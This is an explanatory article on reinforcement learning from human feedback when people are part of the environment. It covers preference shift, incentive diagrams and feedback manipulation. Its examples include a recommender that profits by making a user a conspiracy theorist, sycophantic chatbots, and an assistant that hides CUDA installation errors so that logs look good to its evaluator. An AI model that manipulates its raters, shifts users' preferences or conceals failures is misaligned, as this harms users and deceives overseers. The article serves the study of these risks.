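# Deep reinforcement learning with people in the environment: feedback manipulation and preference shift

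## What changes when a reinforcement learner's environment contains people?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and adjusts itself towards the actions that bring more. Its best-known successes came in board games and video games, where fixed code keeps the score and no move changes the rules for winning. In several of its practical uses, the reward comes from people's responses. Recommender systems choose what a user sees next and count the clicks, and chatbots learn from people's ratings of their answers. A chatbot's answer can alter the opinion of the person who rates it. A system that learns from people can therefore gain reward by doing the task better or by changing the people, and the reward alone does not show which has happened.

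### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a meal assistant app suggests a dinner every evening to a user called Alice, who then scores it out of ten. The state is everything that affects what happens next, including the contents of the fridge and what Alice ate this week. The action is the app's suggestion. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, here Alice's score. The policy is the rule the app learns for choosing an action in each state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) combines these parts into the usual formal model, the Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If Alice's mood or opinions affect how the next evening goes,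 they are also part of the state, even though the app cannot observe them directly.

Training aims at the sum of rewards over a run of steps, known as the return:

R(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γ·R(s₁, a₁) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂) + …, with H terms in all.

Here τ is the sequence of states and actions, H is the horizon (the number of steps whose reward counts), and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

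The designer's choice of horizon H and discount factor γ can change which strategy earns more reward, even if Alice's scores for each evening stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the app can suggest a safe dish every evening, which Alice scores at 6. Alternatively, it can spend the first evening asking tedious questions about her tastes, which she scores at 2, and then suggest dishes she scores at 9. For a myopic system, one with a horizon of a single step, the safe dish scores higher, 6 to 2. Over five evenings without discounting, asking questions first gives the higher total, 38 to 30. With a discount factor of 0.5 over the same five evenings, the safe dish gives the higher total, 11.6 to 10.4.

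Early RL systems stored the policy as a large table with an entry for each state. In *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) explain that most interesting problems have far too many states for this approach. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, puts the number of positions in Go at 10¹⁷⁰. Deep RL replaces the table with a neural network, a many-layered mathematical function whose adjustable parameters can number in the billions, and which can produce a sensible action in states that did not appear in its training. The work that started the field, an algorithm called DQN from the company DeepMind, reached human-level play on some Atari games using only the screen image and the score. When the environment contains people, a network can take a conversation or a browsing history directly as input, whereas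 no table could hold an entry for every conversation.

### Where the person stands

A person can be part of a learner's environment without evaluating what the learner does. The driver in the next lane affects what happens to a self-driving car, but the car's reward depends on arriving safely and promptly, not on what that driver thinks of it. The driver's reactions enter the mathematics through the transition function, a formulation that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes for people and machines that act side by side. The reader of a news site is in the same position if the operator rewards the system for advertising revenue. What the page shows affects what the reader does next, but nobody has asked for the reader's opinion.

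A person can also supply the reward from outside the task. For example, a contractor might watch clips of a simulated robot and mark the better one. The learner can affect the contractor's judgement only through those clips.

A chatbot user who presses a thumbs-up button is both part of the system's environment and the source of its reward. The user's next message and rating both come after the system has been talking to that user. Recommender systems work the same way, with clicks as the reward. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) distinguish direct feedback, such as a comparison or a rating, from indirect feedback that the system gathers by observing people, such as engagement or facial expressions. Unlike someone giving a rating, a person who lingers over a video may not know that the system counts the pause as approval.

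### From comparisons to a policy

A reinforcement learner needs a reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot learning to scramble an egg, where the designer would have to define a good scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings. Rough substitutes can go wrong. Whittlestone and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which the designers rewarded the learner for scoring points, assuming that points meant winning, but the trained boat drove in circles knocking over targets and never finished the race.

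Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the written reward function with a learned one. In the 2017 version, software records the current policy acting and shows a person pairs of clips from the recordings, each one to two seconds long. The person marks the better clip, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these judgments. Ordinary RL then trains the policy to score highly on the reward model, the updated policy produces new recordings, and the process repeats.

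The bridge from verdicts to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If the reward model gives two clips A and B the total scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

When the scores are equal, the probability that the person chooses A is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A leads by one point and 88 per cent if A leads by two. Training the reward model means finding the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, however obvious the choice.

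The method required little human time, since people judged less than 1 per cent of the learner's interactions with its environment. With 700 human comparisons, policies for simulated robots nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. A simulated robot also learned to perform backflips, for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. In Qbert, the policy trained on human feedback never learned to beat the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of the game confuse the people judging them, which would limit what the reward model could learn from their judgments.

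The same loop, with written answers in place of clips, became a standard part of training large language models. Kaufmann and colleagues say it played a decisive role in directing those models towards human objectives.

### Preferences that stand still

All of this assumes that a person's verdicts report preferences that already exist. The 2017 paper says a reward function r "generates" a person's preferences if the person prefers one clip to another whenever its summed reward under r is higher. This r does not depend on time or on what the learner has done to the person. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) based a research programme on the same separation, in which the system learns what to achieve from the user's feedback and how to achieve it by RL. They assumed that a system can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and explicitly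 set aside whose preferences it should serve. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) call the underlying premise the static-preference assumption. Under this assumption, one fixed reward function describes the person, and feedback reveals that function without changing it.

The assumption has practical advantages. Lindner and El-Assady, who want to abandon it, concede that researchers use simple models of people mainly because such models keep the learning problem tractable. Richer models can also perform worse. Critch and Krueger report experiments by Milli and Dragan in which robots that took human actions literally were more robust than robots that interpreted the actions as deliberate teaching, even when the people were trying to teach. Assuming fixed preferences is probably accurate enough for a contractor who spends an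 afternoon judging backflips, but it looks much weaker for someone who talks to the same system every day about their health or politics.

Collecting fresh feedback does not solve the problem of shifting preferences. The 2017 reward model is fitted to all the comparisons gathered so far, so if a rater's standards changed halfway through, the fitted function might match neither the old standards nor the new ones. Discarding the old comparisons would fix the mismatch, but the system would then always follow the rater's latest preferences, including any that the system itself had caused.

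### What an action can change in a person

Suppose Alice has told the meal assistant she wants to eat more healthily. A better dinner and certain changes in Alice will both raise her score.

The app can change what she observes. If it omits the salt and calorie figures whenever they are bad, she will score an unhealthy dinner as though it were healthy. It can also change what she believes. It may show her every figure but assure her that these amounts are harmless for someone her age, and she scores the dinner accordingly. Or it can change what she wants, which is the case Carroll and colleagues describe. Their imagined assistant learns during training that soothing Alice's worries about her health leads to more satisfaction than continuing to encourage her to eat well. It ends up supporting her in a routine of unhealthy eating, and Alice is truly satisfied.

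Hiding the figures and giving the false assurance are both forms of feedback manipulation, which means getting better feedback by acting on the person who gives it rather than by doing the task better. The change in what Alice wants is a preference shift. The two call for different treatment because, after feedback manipulation, the score is still wrong by Alice's own standard. If she sees the figures or learns that the assurance was false, she will withdraw the score. After a preference shift, she may know all the facts and stand by it. The Alice who first installed the app might be horrified, but the present Alice is not mistaken about anything she is eating.

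Critch and Krueger's notation makes the difference between feedback manipulation and preference shift exact. They write B for the mapping from a person's preferences p to the person's behaviour b, so inferring preferences means observing b and solving B(p) = b for p. B depends partly on the person's beliefs, attention and memory. A learner that hides a figure from Alice or plants a false belief therefore changes B, and anyone who solves the equation with the old B will infer preferences she does not have. If the learner shifts her preferences instead, it changes p, and solving the equation correctly gives her new preferences.

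In practice, it can be hard to separate a change in beliefs from a change in preferences. Soothing someone's worries about their health may work by persuading them that the risk is small, which changes a belief. After a year of happily eating takeaways, though, they may also have less desire for a healthy diet, so correcting the belief would no longer bring back the old score. Carroll and colleagues group preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single "cognitive state" because any of them can affect how a person evaluates an action. Preferences can also shift without deception or harm, as when a music service introduces a listener to jazz.

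In 2018, Leike and colleagues distinguished two ways a learner can obtain reward that its designers never meant to give. Reward gaming exploits a mistake in the reward function, while reward tampering interferes with the process that produces the reward. Feedback manipulation belongs to the second category, because they list the feedback that trains the reward model as a target of tampering, along with the observations the model relies on. A more accurate reward model could in principle cure gaming, but they thought that preventing tampering might require protecting the process itself, including the feedback. Their example was Super Mario World, a video game that lets a player execute arbitrary code from inside the game, and they admitted that such cases were somewhat contrived. When the feedback comes from a person in conversation with the system, tampering requires no software exploit and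 may take only a reassuring sentence.

An RL system can manipulate feedback or shift people's preferences without planning to deceive anyone, because RL strengthens whatever behaviour preceded high reward. A chatbot can become sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear, because agreeable answers scored well. Whittlestone and colleagues point out that the usual term "agent" does not imply that the system is aware or responsible.

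### How the concern took shape

Researchers were training systems on human judgements before they began to worry that the systems might influence the people judging them. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the approach through TAMER, a 2009 method in which people rated a system's behaviour as they watched it, and two 2011 papers that independently proposed learning from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues later applied the approach to deep RL, arguing that if people could communicate their actual objectives to a learner, there would be less reason to fear a mismatch between its objectives and theirs.

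Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) brought recommender systems into the discussion. As Whittlestone and colleagues summarise it, Russell argued that algorithms designed to maximise clicks had changed users' preferences to make the users more predictable, moved them towards more extreme content, and even contributed to the resurgence of fascism. In his later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell describes the same mechanism but claims only that it "may be contributing" to polarisation. He reasons from the algorithms' objective and presents no measurements of users. His argument applies to a platform only if its training counts later clicks as well as the next one, and if the content it can show is capable of making people more predictable. Engagement figures cannot show whether a platform is changing preferences in this way because, as Whittlestone and colleagues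 observe, engagement rises both when people find more that they genuinely enjoy and when they see more that provokes them. Such platforms were already using RL by 2021, and Whittlestone and colleagues list Facebook's notifications among its early applications.

Critch and Krueger's ARCHES, a 2020 survey of 29 research directions, widened the concern from recommenders to any system that models people. They described possible side effects of each direction. A system with precise knowledge of someone's preferences could satisfy the short-term ones to win that person's trust and exploit it later. A sufficiently detailed model of a person's beliefs could be used to work out what that person would need to see or hear to be convinced of something. Models of human cognition can readily be used to manipulate people, and they cited social media platforms that already used models of their users to build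 addictive features. These risks complicate attempts to drop the assumption that preferences are static, because a model good enough to tell a changed belief from a changed desire is also good enough to help produce either.

Several papers from 2022 examined preference change itself. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argued that a recommender trained over long horizons has a direct incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy, and that designers should estimate such shifts before deploying a system. Russell asked whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the same person in 2035, or some average over time. He also noted that this problem is familiar in human societies, where culture and propaganda mold people's preferences to suit existing power structures.

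Lindner and El-Assady examined how RL researchers model the people who give feedback. The Boltzmann distribution of their title is the assumption that people choose an option with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward, which is the form of the Bradley–Terry formula above. They called for models that are personal, because a novice and an expert can judge different things; contextual, because a doctor may weigh a system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant; and dynamic, because knowledge, energy and motivation change during an interaction. Their paper lists eighteen research questions and reports no experiments. They treat change mostly as something the learner must adapt to, and say little about change the learner causes. Two years later, Carroll, Foote and colleagues formalized change caused by the learner in the Dynamic Reward MDP, a decision model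 in which the person's reward function can change, including through the system's own actions.

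## Why does maximising reward give a learner reason to change people?

When a meal assistant raises Alice's scores by soothing her worries, its actions affect its reward through her state of mind. Researchers draw such dependencies as causal influence diagrams, which show, before any training, which parts of its environment a learner could gain by changing. Whether changing a person would increase the learner's total reward then depends on how much reward it gives up to make the change, how much it gains later, and how far ahead the training counts reward.

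### Tracing a path from action to reward

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use these diagrams to work out when an RL system could gain by interfering with the process that produces its reward. Squares stand for the learner's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for all other variables. A solid arrow from X to Y means that X may affect Y. A dotted arrow into a decision marks information available to the learner at the time of that decision. The arrows never form a loop, so each evening of the meal assistant's work needs its own set of shapes.

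In the assistant's diagram, arrows run from tonight's suggestion to tonight's dinner, and from dinner to tonight's score. If the suggestion can also affect how Alice feels about salt, another arrow runs from it to her opinions tomorrow, and from there to tomorrow's score. Everitt and colleagues say a learner has an instrumental goal when it can cause some event and that event would increase its reward. Both conditions can hold only if there is a directed path, meaning a chain of arrows that all point forward, from a decision through the event to a reward. Alice's opinions lie on such a path. Even if she scores soup higher on cold evenings, the weather isn't on one because no suggestion changes it.

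Such a path makes possible what is technically called an instrumental control incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains this with a thought experiment in which the learner can choose how its decision affects one variable, independently of the decision's other effects. If that choice would matter, the learner has an instrumental control incentive on the variable. Suppose the assistant could serve Alice the same dinner and separately choose whether she finishes it relaxed or worried about her blood pressure. If tomorrow's score would differ between the two cases, the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on Alice's worries.

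Some paths give a learner a reason to find things out from people but not to change them. The meal assistant can spend an evening asking Alice tedious questions, and her answers affect later scores only through the suggestions the app bases on them. Everitt and colleagues point out that when every path from a variable to reward runs through the learner's later actions, the only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. The app therefore gains from clear answers but not from pushing Alice towards a particular one, unless the pushing also changes her tastes, which would add a path that bypasses the app's decisions.

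A designer can overlook a path from recommendation to reward when it runs through a variable the system does not record. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, start with a simple diagram in which a news recommender's state is its record of a user's clicks. They then imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the cover photos. The recommender's records of the two are identical, but an article on federal politics is more likely to attract the first student. A correct diagram therefore needs a circle for interests that the clicks do not capture, with an arrow from those interests to the next clicks. It also needs an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later interests, since what people read may change what they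 care about. Together these arrows form a path from recommendation to reward through the user's interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that no practical redesign of the recorded state easily removes the link between hidden interests and clicks.

### What a path leaves open

Everitt and colleagues conclude that a diagram can establish that instrumental goals are absent, but never that they are present. A missing path rules out an incentive, but an arrow from X to Y means only that Y can depend on X, and in a particular case it may not. For example, Alice may have formed her views on salt years ago, so that nothing an app suggests will change them.

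*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proves that a diagram with a single decision is "compatible with" a control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a reward. "Compatible" means that at least one way of filling in the numbers produces the incentive. The proof in *Agent Incentives* (2021) builds such a case by making every variable on the path copy the one before it and keeping everything off the path at zero. A decision of 1 then produces a reward of 1, and if X behaved as though the decision had been 0, the reward would fall to 0. Real people are unlikely to pass on a system's choices so faithfully, so the size of the effect has to be measured.

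A trained system may not act on an incentive. In this literature, an incentive means that some behaviour would bring more reward, given the objective and the environment. Training may not find that behaviour, for example if the learner has little data or a small network. Everitt and colleagues expect instrumental goals to matter mainly for systems capable enough to exploit them, and leave open whether exploiting them takes advanced causal reasoning. An incentive is also different from an intention. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act*, intention concerns why a system chose its policy, whereas a control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable. A path to reward through users' opinions is therefore not evidence that a recommender intends to change them.

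### A decision model with a changing person

Deciding whether influence pays takes numbers, including numbers for how the person's own evaluations change. The Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, of Carroll and colleagues has five parts, M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R⟩:

- S is the set of external states, such as what is in the fridge.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states θ the person can be in.
- A is the set of actions.
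- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in external state s with the person in cognitive state θ, leads to external state s′ and cognitive state θ′. One function governs both changes together.
- R(s, a, s′; θ) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ assigns to taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. Each θ has its own reward function.

Carroll and colleagues use a DR-MDP even though an ordinary MDP could include Alice's opinions in its state. They argue that such an MDP is usually read as scoring every step by the opinions Alice holds at that step, which implicitly decides which of her opinions count. A DR-MDP leaves that choice open, because the opinions she holds at any time can be used to score any step.

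Scoring each step by the person's current state gives what they call real-time reward:

U = R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₁) + …, with H terms in all.

This objective is the closest of the eight they compare to how RL recommender systems work in practice. A click on Thursday reflects the user's preferences on Thursday, even if the system changed those preferences by what it showed them on Monday to make the click more likely.

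Saying that a system influenced someone also requires a baseline for what would have happened otherwise. The DR-MDP uses the inaction policy, which does nothing at every step. The person may still change under this policy, and Carroll and colleagues call the resulting probabilities over sequences θ₀, θ₁, … the natural reward evolution. A policy influences the person if it produces different probabilities from these. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy under it influences the person. If some optimal policies influence the person and others do not, there is no incentive in this sense.

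This definition includes some cases that don't involve a control incentive. Suppose a designer rewards a recommender only for being unpredictable. The best policy picks items at random, and random items might well change how people's tastes would otherwise have developed. The objective doesn't depend on those tastes, so researchers who work with diagrams would call the change a side effect. Carroll and colleagues include it because the person changes whenever the optimisation succeeds.

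The weak point of the definition is the baseline, because the same policy could count as influence under one baseline but not another. A news feed has to show something, unlike a chatbot, which can stay silent. In one of their examples, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as equivalent to doing nothing because a feed ranked by upvotes would serve it by default, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

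### Bob and the conspiracy content

Carroll and colleagues apply these definitions to a user called Bob. At each step an AI system either does nothing or exposes Bob to conspiracy theories. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The natural Bob never wants to see such content, even if he were to become a believer. The influenced Bob always wants it. Their scores for a single step are:

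| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

If the system always does nothing, it earns 10 at each step. If it always shows the content, it earns −100 at the first step, while the natural Bob is still evaluating it, and 100 at every step after that. Over H steps, the totals are 10H for doing nothing and 100H − 200 for showing the content. Doing nothing earns more over two steps (20 versus 0), but showing the content earns more over three (100 versus 30). For three or more steps, the policy with the highest real-time reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one. The system's first action can affect later reward by changing Bob's cognitive state at both the two-step and three-step horizons, but influencing him gives a higher total only at the longer one.

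With these scores and an unlimited number of steps, influencing Bob pays only if the discount factor is above 0.55.

Carroll and colleagues chose these illustrative numbers as plausible answers that Bob might give in each state. A harsher fixed penalty than −100 for being turned into a conspiracy theorist would only raise the horizon at which influencing Bob yields more reward. If the natural Bob scored the content at −10,000, influence would yield more reward only once the horizon reached 113 steps. To rule it out at every horizon, his penalty would have to grow with the horizon. Carroll and colleagues compare inflating the penalty in this way to strategic voting. If the natural Bob may inflate his scores to outvote his future self, the influenced Bob may do the same, and the escalation never ends. They also note that adding the two Bobs' scores assumes that a point means the same to both,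 which philosophers dispute.

In another of their examples, influencing the person increases total reward even though neither version of them wants it. The original person scores doing nothing at 5 and the influencing action at 0. The changed person scores them at 25 and 20, so both versions prefer doing nothing by 5 points. Over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15, while influencing them for two steps and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Influence earns more only because the changed person scores both actions higher.

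### When influence always pays in the end

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a person with only two possible cognitive states. The model is finite and leaves nothing to chance, one particular action changes the person, and the change is permanent. Write θ₀ for the original cognitive state, θ₁ for the changed one, s₀ for the starting state of the world and s₁ for the state just after the influencing action. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average reward per step that policy π earns in the long run when it starts from s and θ. Suppose some policy π satisfies

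r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where ε is a positive number and the maximum runs over all policies π₀ that never influence the person. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon H.

If the changed person can yield more reward per step than the original person ever could, a learner that looks far enough ahead does best by changing them. This condition does not depend on how much reward the learner loses while bringing the change about. The proof uses a policy that reaches the influencing action as quickly as possible and then behaves like π. The number of steps before the change is fixed, so their effect on the average reward shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. Eventually the policy's total reward exceeds that of any non-influencing policy by more than ε times the number of steps. A finite model has a finite number of non-influencing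 policies that do not randomise, so one horizon is long enough to beat them all.

The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he recovers whenever the system does nothing. If his conversion were permanent, the long-run average reward would be 100 per step with influence and 10 without. Compared with doing nothing, the system would lose 110 points on the first step and gain 90 on each later one, so influence would again give the higher total from the third step on. A larger initial loss would only delay that point.

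The theorem is hard to apply to a real audience, because someone would have to show that the audience has a changed state that yields more reward per step and that the system's actions can bring it about. The theorem also counts every future step in full, without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.5, influencing Bob never increases the total discounted reward, however many steps are added. Finally, the theorem describes optimal policies, which a learner with limited data may never find.

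### Whether a short horizon is safe

If influencing people raises reward only after a delay, an obvious remedy is to train systems that ignore the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) explain why in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, their term for an algorithm causing a change in its own inputs, such as who uses a recommender or what those people like. Such a shift can improve only future performance, so a learner that counts only immediate reward has no incentive to cause one. They see an advantage in this over rewarding a system for keeping people as they are, because good arguments and evidence also change people's minds, and a system should not have a reason to prevent that.

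Other researchers had given examples in which a one-step learner does have an incentive to influence people, and some had suggested lengthening the horizon. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of a longer horizon. First, it makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes ten steps to talk someone into a belief, a learner trained on five-step episodes cannot do it during training. Second, it gives influence more time to earn back the reward given up to exert it, as with Bob. Third, it can bring later damage into the reward, so that influence that increased total reward over a few steps no longer does.

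All three effects appear in one of the cases they construct. Changing the person takes two steps, each earning −10. The steps after that earn 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing earns 1 at every step.

| Horizon | Total from influencing | Total from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

With a horizon of one step, the person cannot change in time to affect any score. Influencing the person is possible but suboptimal from two to five steps, optimal from six to fifteen, and suboptimal again from sixteen on. A designer who cut the horizon from twenty steps to ten, hoping to make the system safer, would therefore create an incentive to influence the person. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is optimal for every odd horizon and suboptimal for every even one, though they expect most real cases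 to be simpler.

Clickbait is a common example of the harm a short horizon can do. A misleading headline gets more immediate engagement than ordinary news, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the quality of the recommendations, so every later item gets less engagement. A learner that plans further ahead takes this loss into account and serves ordinary news. A one-step learner ignores the loss and picks the clickbait, so it changes the user for the worse even though it was supposed to have no reason to change anyone.

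The far-sighted learner's behaviour also depends on how its horizon is defined. If training uses fixed-length episodes, the best policy in this example serves news until the last step and then clickbait, because the resulting distrust comes after the episode ends, when reward no longer counts. If the learner instead plans a fixed number of steps ahead from each step, there is no last step, and it keeps serving news as long as that number is at least two.

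YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations to address this problem, and Carroll and colleagues say its test was successful. They hypothesise that the same change might also let a recommender discover how to form addictive habits, which takes longer than writing a misleading title. They know of no settled evidence on whether current RL recommenders find harmful long-term strategies.

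### How training can bring the future back in

A designer may decide that a short horizon is the lesser risk and set the discount factor to zero. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this setting works as intended. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden if the learner would not pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training, and revealed if it would. Ignoring future reward is meant to hide the incentive to influence people, but the incentive is still present, so another part of the training process could reveal it.

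Their test for RL involves no people, simulated or real. It reduces the problem to a choice between a gain now and a better situation later, in the form of a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers reward by 0.5 at the current step and raises it by 1 at the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step and one that always defects averages −0.5, so cooperating is better in the long run. But defecting gives more reward at the current step whatever the previous move was, so a learner that counts only the current step should defect. Cooperation represents influence in this test because it gives up reward now for better conditions later, and a learner that mostly cooperates fails.

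Ordinary learners with a discount factor of zero almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning systems, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They tested populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and short intervals between copying, the learners often failed, although the rewards and each learner's own updates were the same as before. Population-based training selects learners by their reward on the last step of each interval, and cooperating on the step before raises that reward, so the copying spreads cooperation through the population.

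The failures persisted even when selection took place after every step, so a longer time horizon cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also exploits a correlation, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, and its current reward includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation. To separate the two explanations, they tried an outer loop that maximises the summed reward of the last few steps. It produced cooperation only when it summed over more than one step, as expected if the longer horizon has an effect.

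For the correlation, they used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, with no outer loop. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5 under the table, so the algorithm should defect. But because a learner tends to repeat its moves, most of its defections follow defections and earn −0.5, while most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0, and the estimates can end up nearly equal. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner settled into cooperating most of the time. To get this result, the researchers had to fix the first state as "cooperated" and give the learner one artificial memory of a defection that had gone badly. Without this kind of starting point, it always learned to defect. The Q-learning runs show that such a failure can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it would.

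The same researchers simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article at the top of the page always raised that user type's interest in its topic, and users came back more often when the top article suited them. A small neural network learned to predict clicks. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training made the predictions improve faster. It also made the mix of users and their interests shift faster, and interests moved further overall. At equal accuracy, learners with population-based training caused more change than those without it when accuracy was above 60 per cent, but less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues think this suggests that only fairly strong predictors can pick up the incentive that population-based training reveals.

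The researchers stress that they built the influence into this simulation, and their finding is about how much an outer loop increases it. The pattern held only if the user types started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than its interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans add that small networks under population-based training do not represent the deep RL used in recent recommender research. One remedy rotates learners among copies of the environment so that none stays to benefit from the changes it made. It worked well in the prisoner's dilemma but failed in the recommender.

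A platform can lengthen a short horizon without a population of learners. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that predicts how long a user's whole session will last if it shows each candidate video, then shows the one with the highest prediction. YouTube optimised session watch time in this way in 2016. Each choice looks myopic because the system does no planning, but session length also depends on the videos that follow. When engineers retrain the predictor on sessions from the deployed system, the new predictions reflect the system's current behaviour. Choosing the video with the highest new prediction improves that behaviour, and the next round of data updates the predictions again. This alternation is policy iteration, a standard RL method, and with sufficiently accurate predictions it converges on the best policy for the entire session. The effective horizon is then the longest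 one in the metric, however the designers describe the system. On real platforms, noisy predictions, changing audiences and extra filtering steps may weaken the effect, and Carroll and colleagues say nobody has yet studied by how much.

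## How can a learner win approval by misleading the people who judge it?

If the people who score a learner's work get the facts wrong, the learner can gain reward without changing what anybody wants. A contractor who compares clips of a simulated robot can judge only what the camera shows, so training favours behaviour that looks good on camera. Expert evaluators face the same problem if they see only part of what happened or have too little time to check it.

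### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Mathematical analyses of RLHF had usually assumed that evaluators observe everything. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop that assumption. They give the example of chatbots that read web pages in the background, where users press thumbs up or thumbs down without seeing those pages.

In their model, a full history s of what happened produces a record o(s), and the evaluator sees only the record. The evaluator's belief B(s′ | o) gives the probability of each possible history s′ in light of the record. The evaluator then judges the record by the average return over those histories:

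G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′), summed over all histories s′.

G(s′) is the return that history s′ would have by the evaluator's own standards if they could see all of it. Comparisons between records follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with these averages in place of the true returns. Given unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns G_obs instead of G and trains the policy to produce records that look good, even though the evaluator answers honestly and the algorithm works as designed.

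Lang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI assistant whose task is to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. The evaluator reads only the log. The assistant can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a command that discards error messages. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator cannot tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error.

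Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all attempts to install CUDA succeed. A success is worth 10 to the user, and skipping CUDA is worth 0. A failure is worth −4 if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, because the user then takes longer to find the fault. An evaluator who sees a log that doesn't mention CUDA thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure, and so values the log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

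| | True average | Average as judged from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 0 | −0.6 |
| Install, errors shown | 3 | 3 |
| Install, errors hidden | 2 | 4.7 |

Showing errors is best for the user, but RLHF trains the assistant to hide them.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure two kinds of mistake. The overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it does not. A policy exhibits deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its average E⁺ and average G_obs are both higher. In the example, the reference is the policy that shows errors. Hiding them raises the average E⁺ from 0 to 2.7 and the average G_obs from 3 to 4.7.

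A more suspicious evaluator would remove the learner's incentive to hide errors. Once the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above two thirds, a log that shows no errors looks worse than one with a visible error.

Suspicion can cause a different failure. Suppose only a quarter of attempts succeed. Installing with errors shown is then worth −0.5 on average, so the assistant should skip CUDA. An evaluator who thinks that 90 per cent of silent logs conceal a failure will value skipping at −5.4, and RLHF will train the assistant to attempt the installation anyway. This is overjustification, in which a policy has both a lower average E⁻ and a lower true return than the reference policy. The evaluator gets a more accurate picture, but the user gets a worse result on average. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how hard they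 worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

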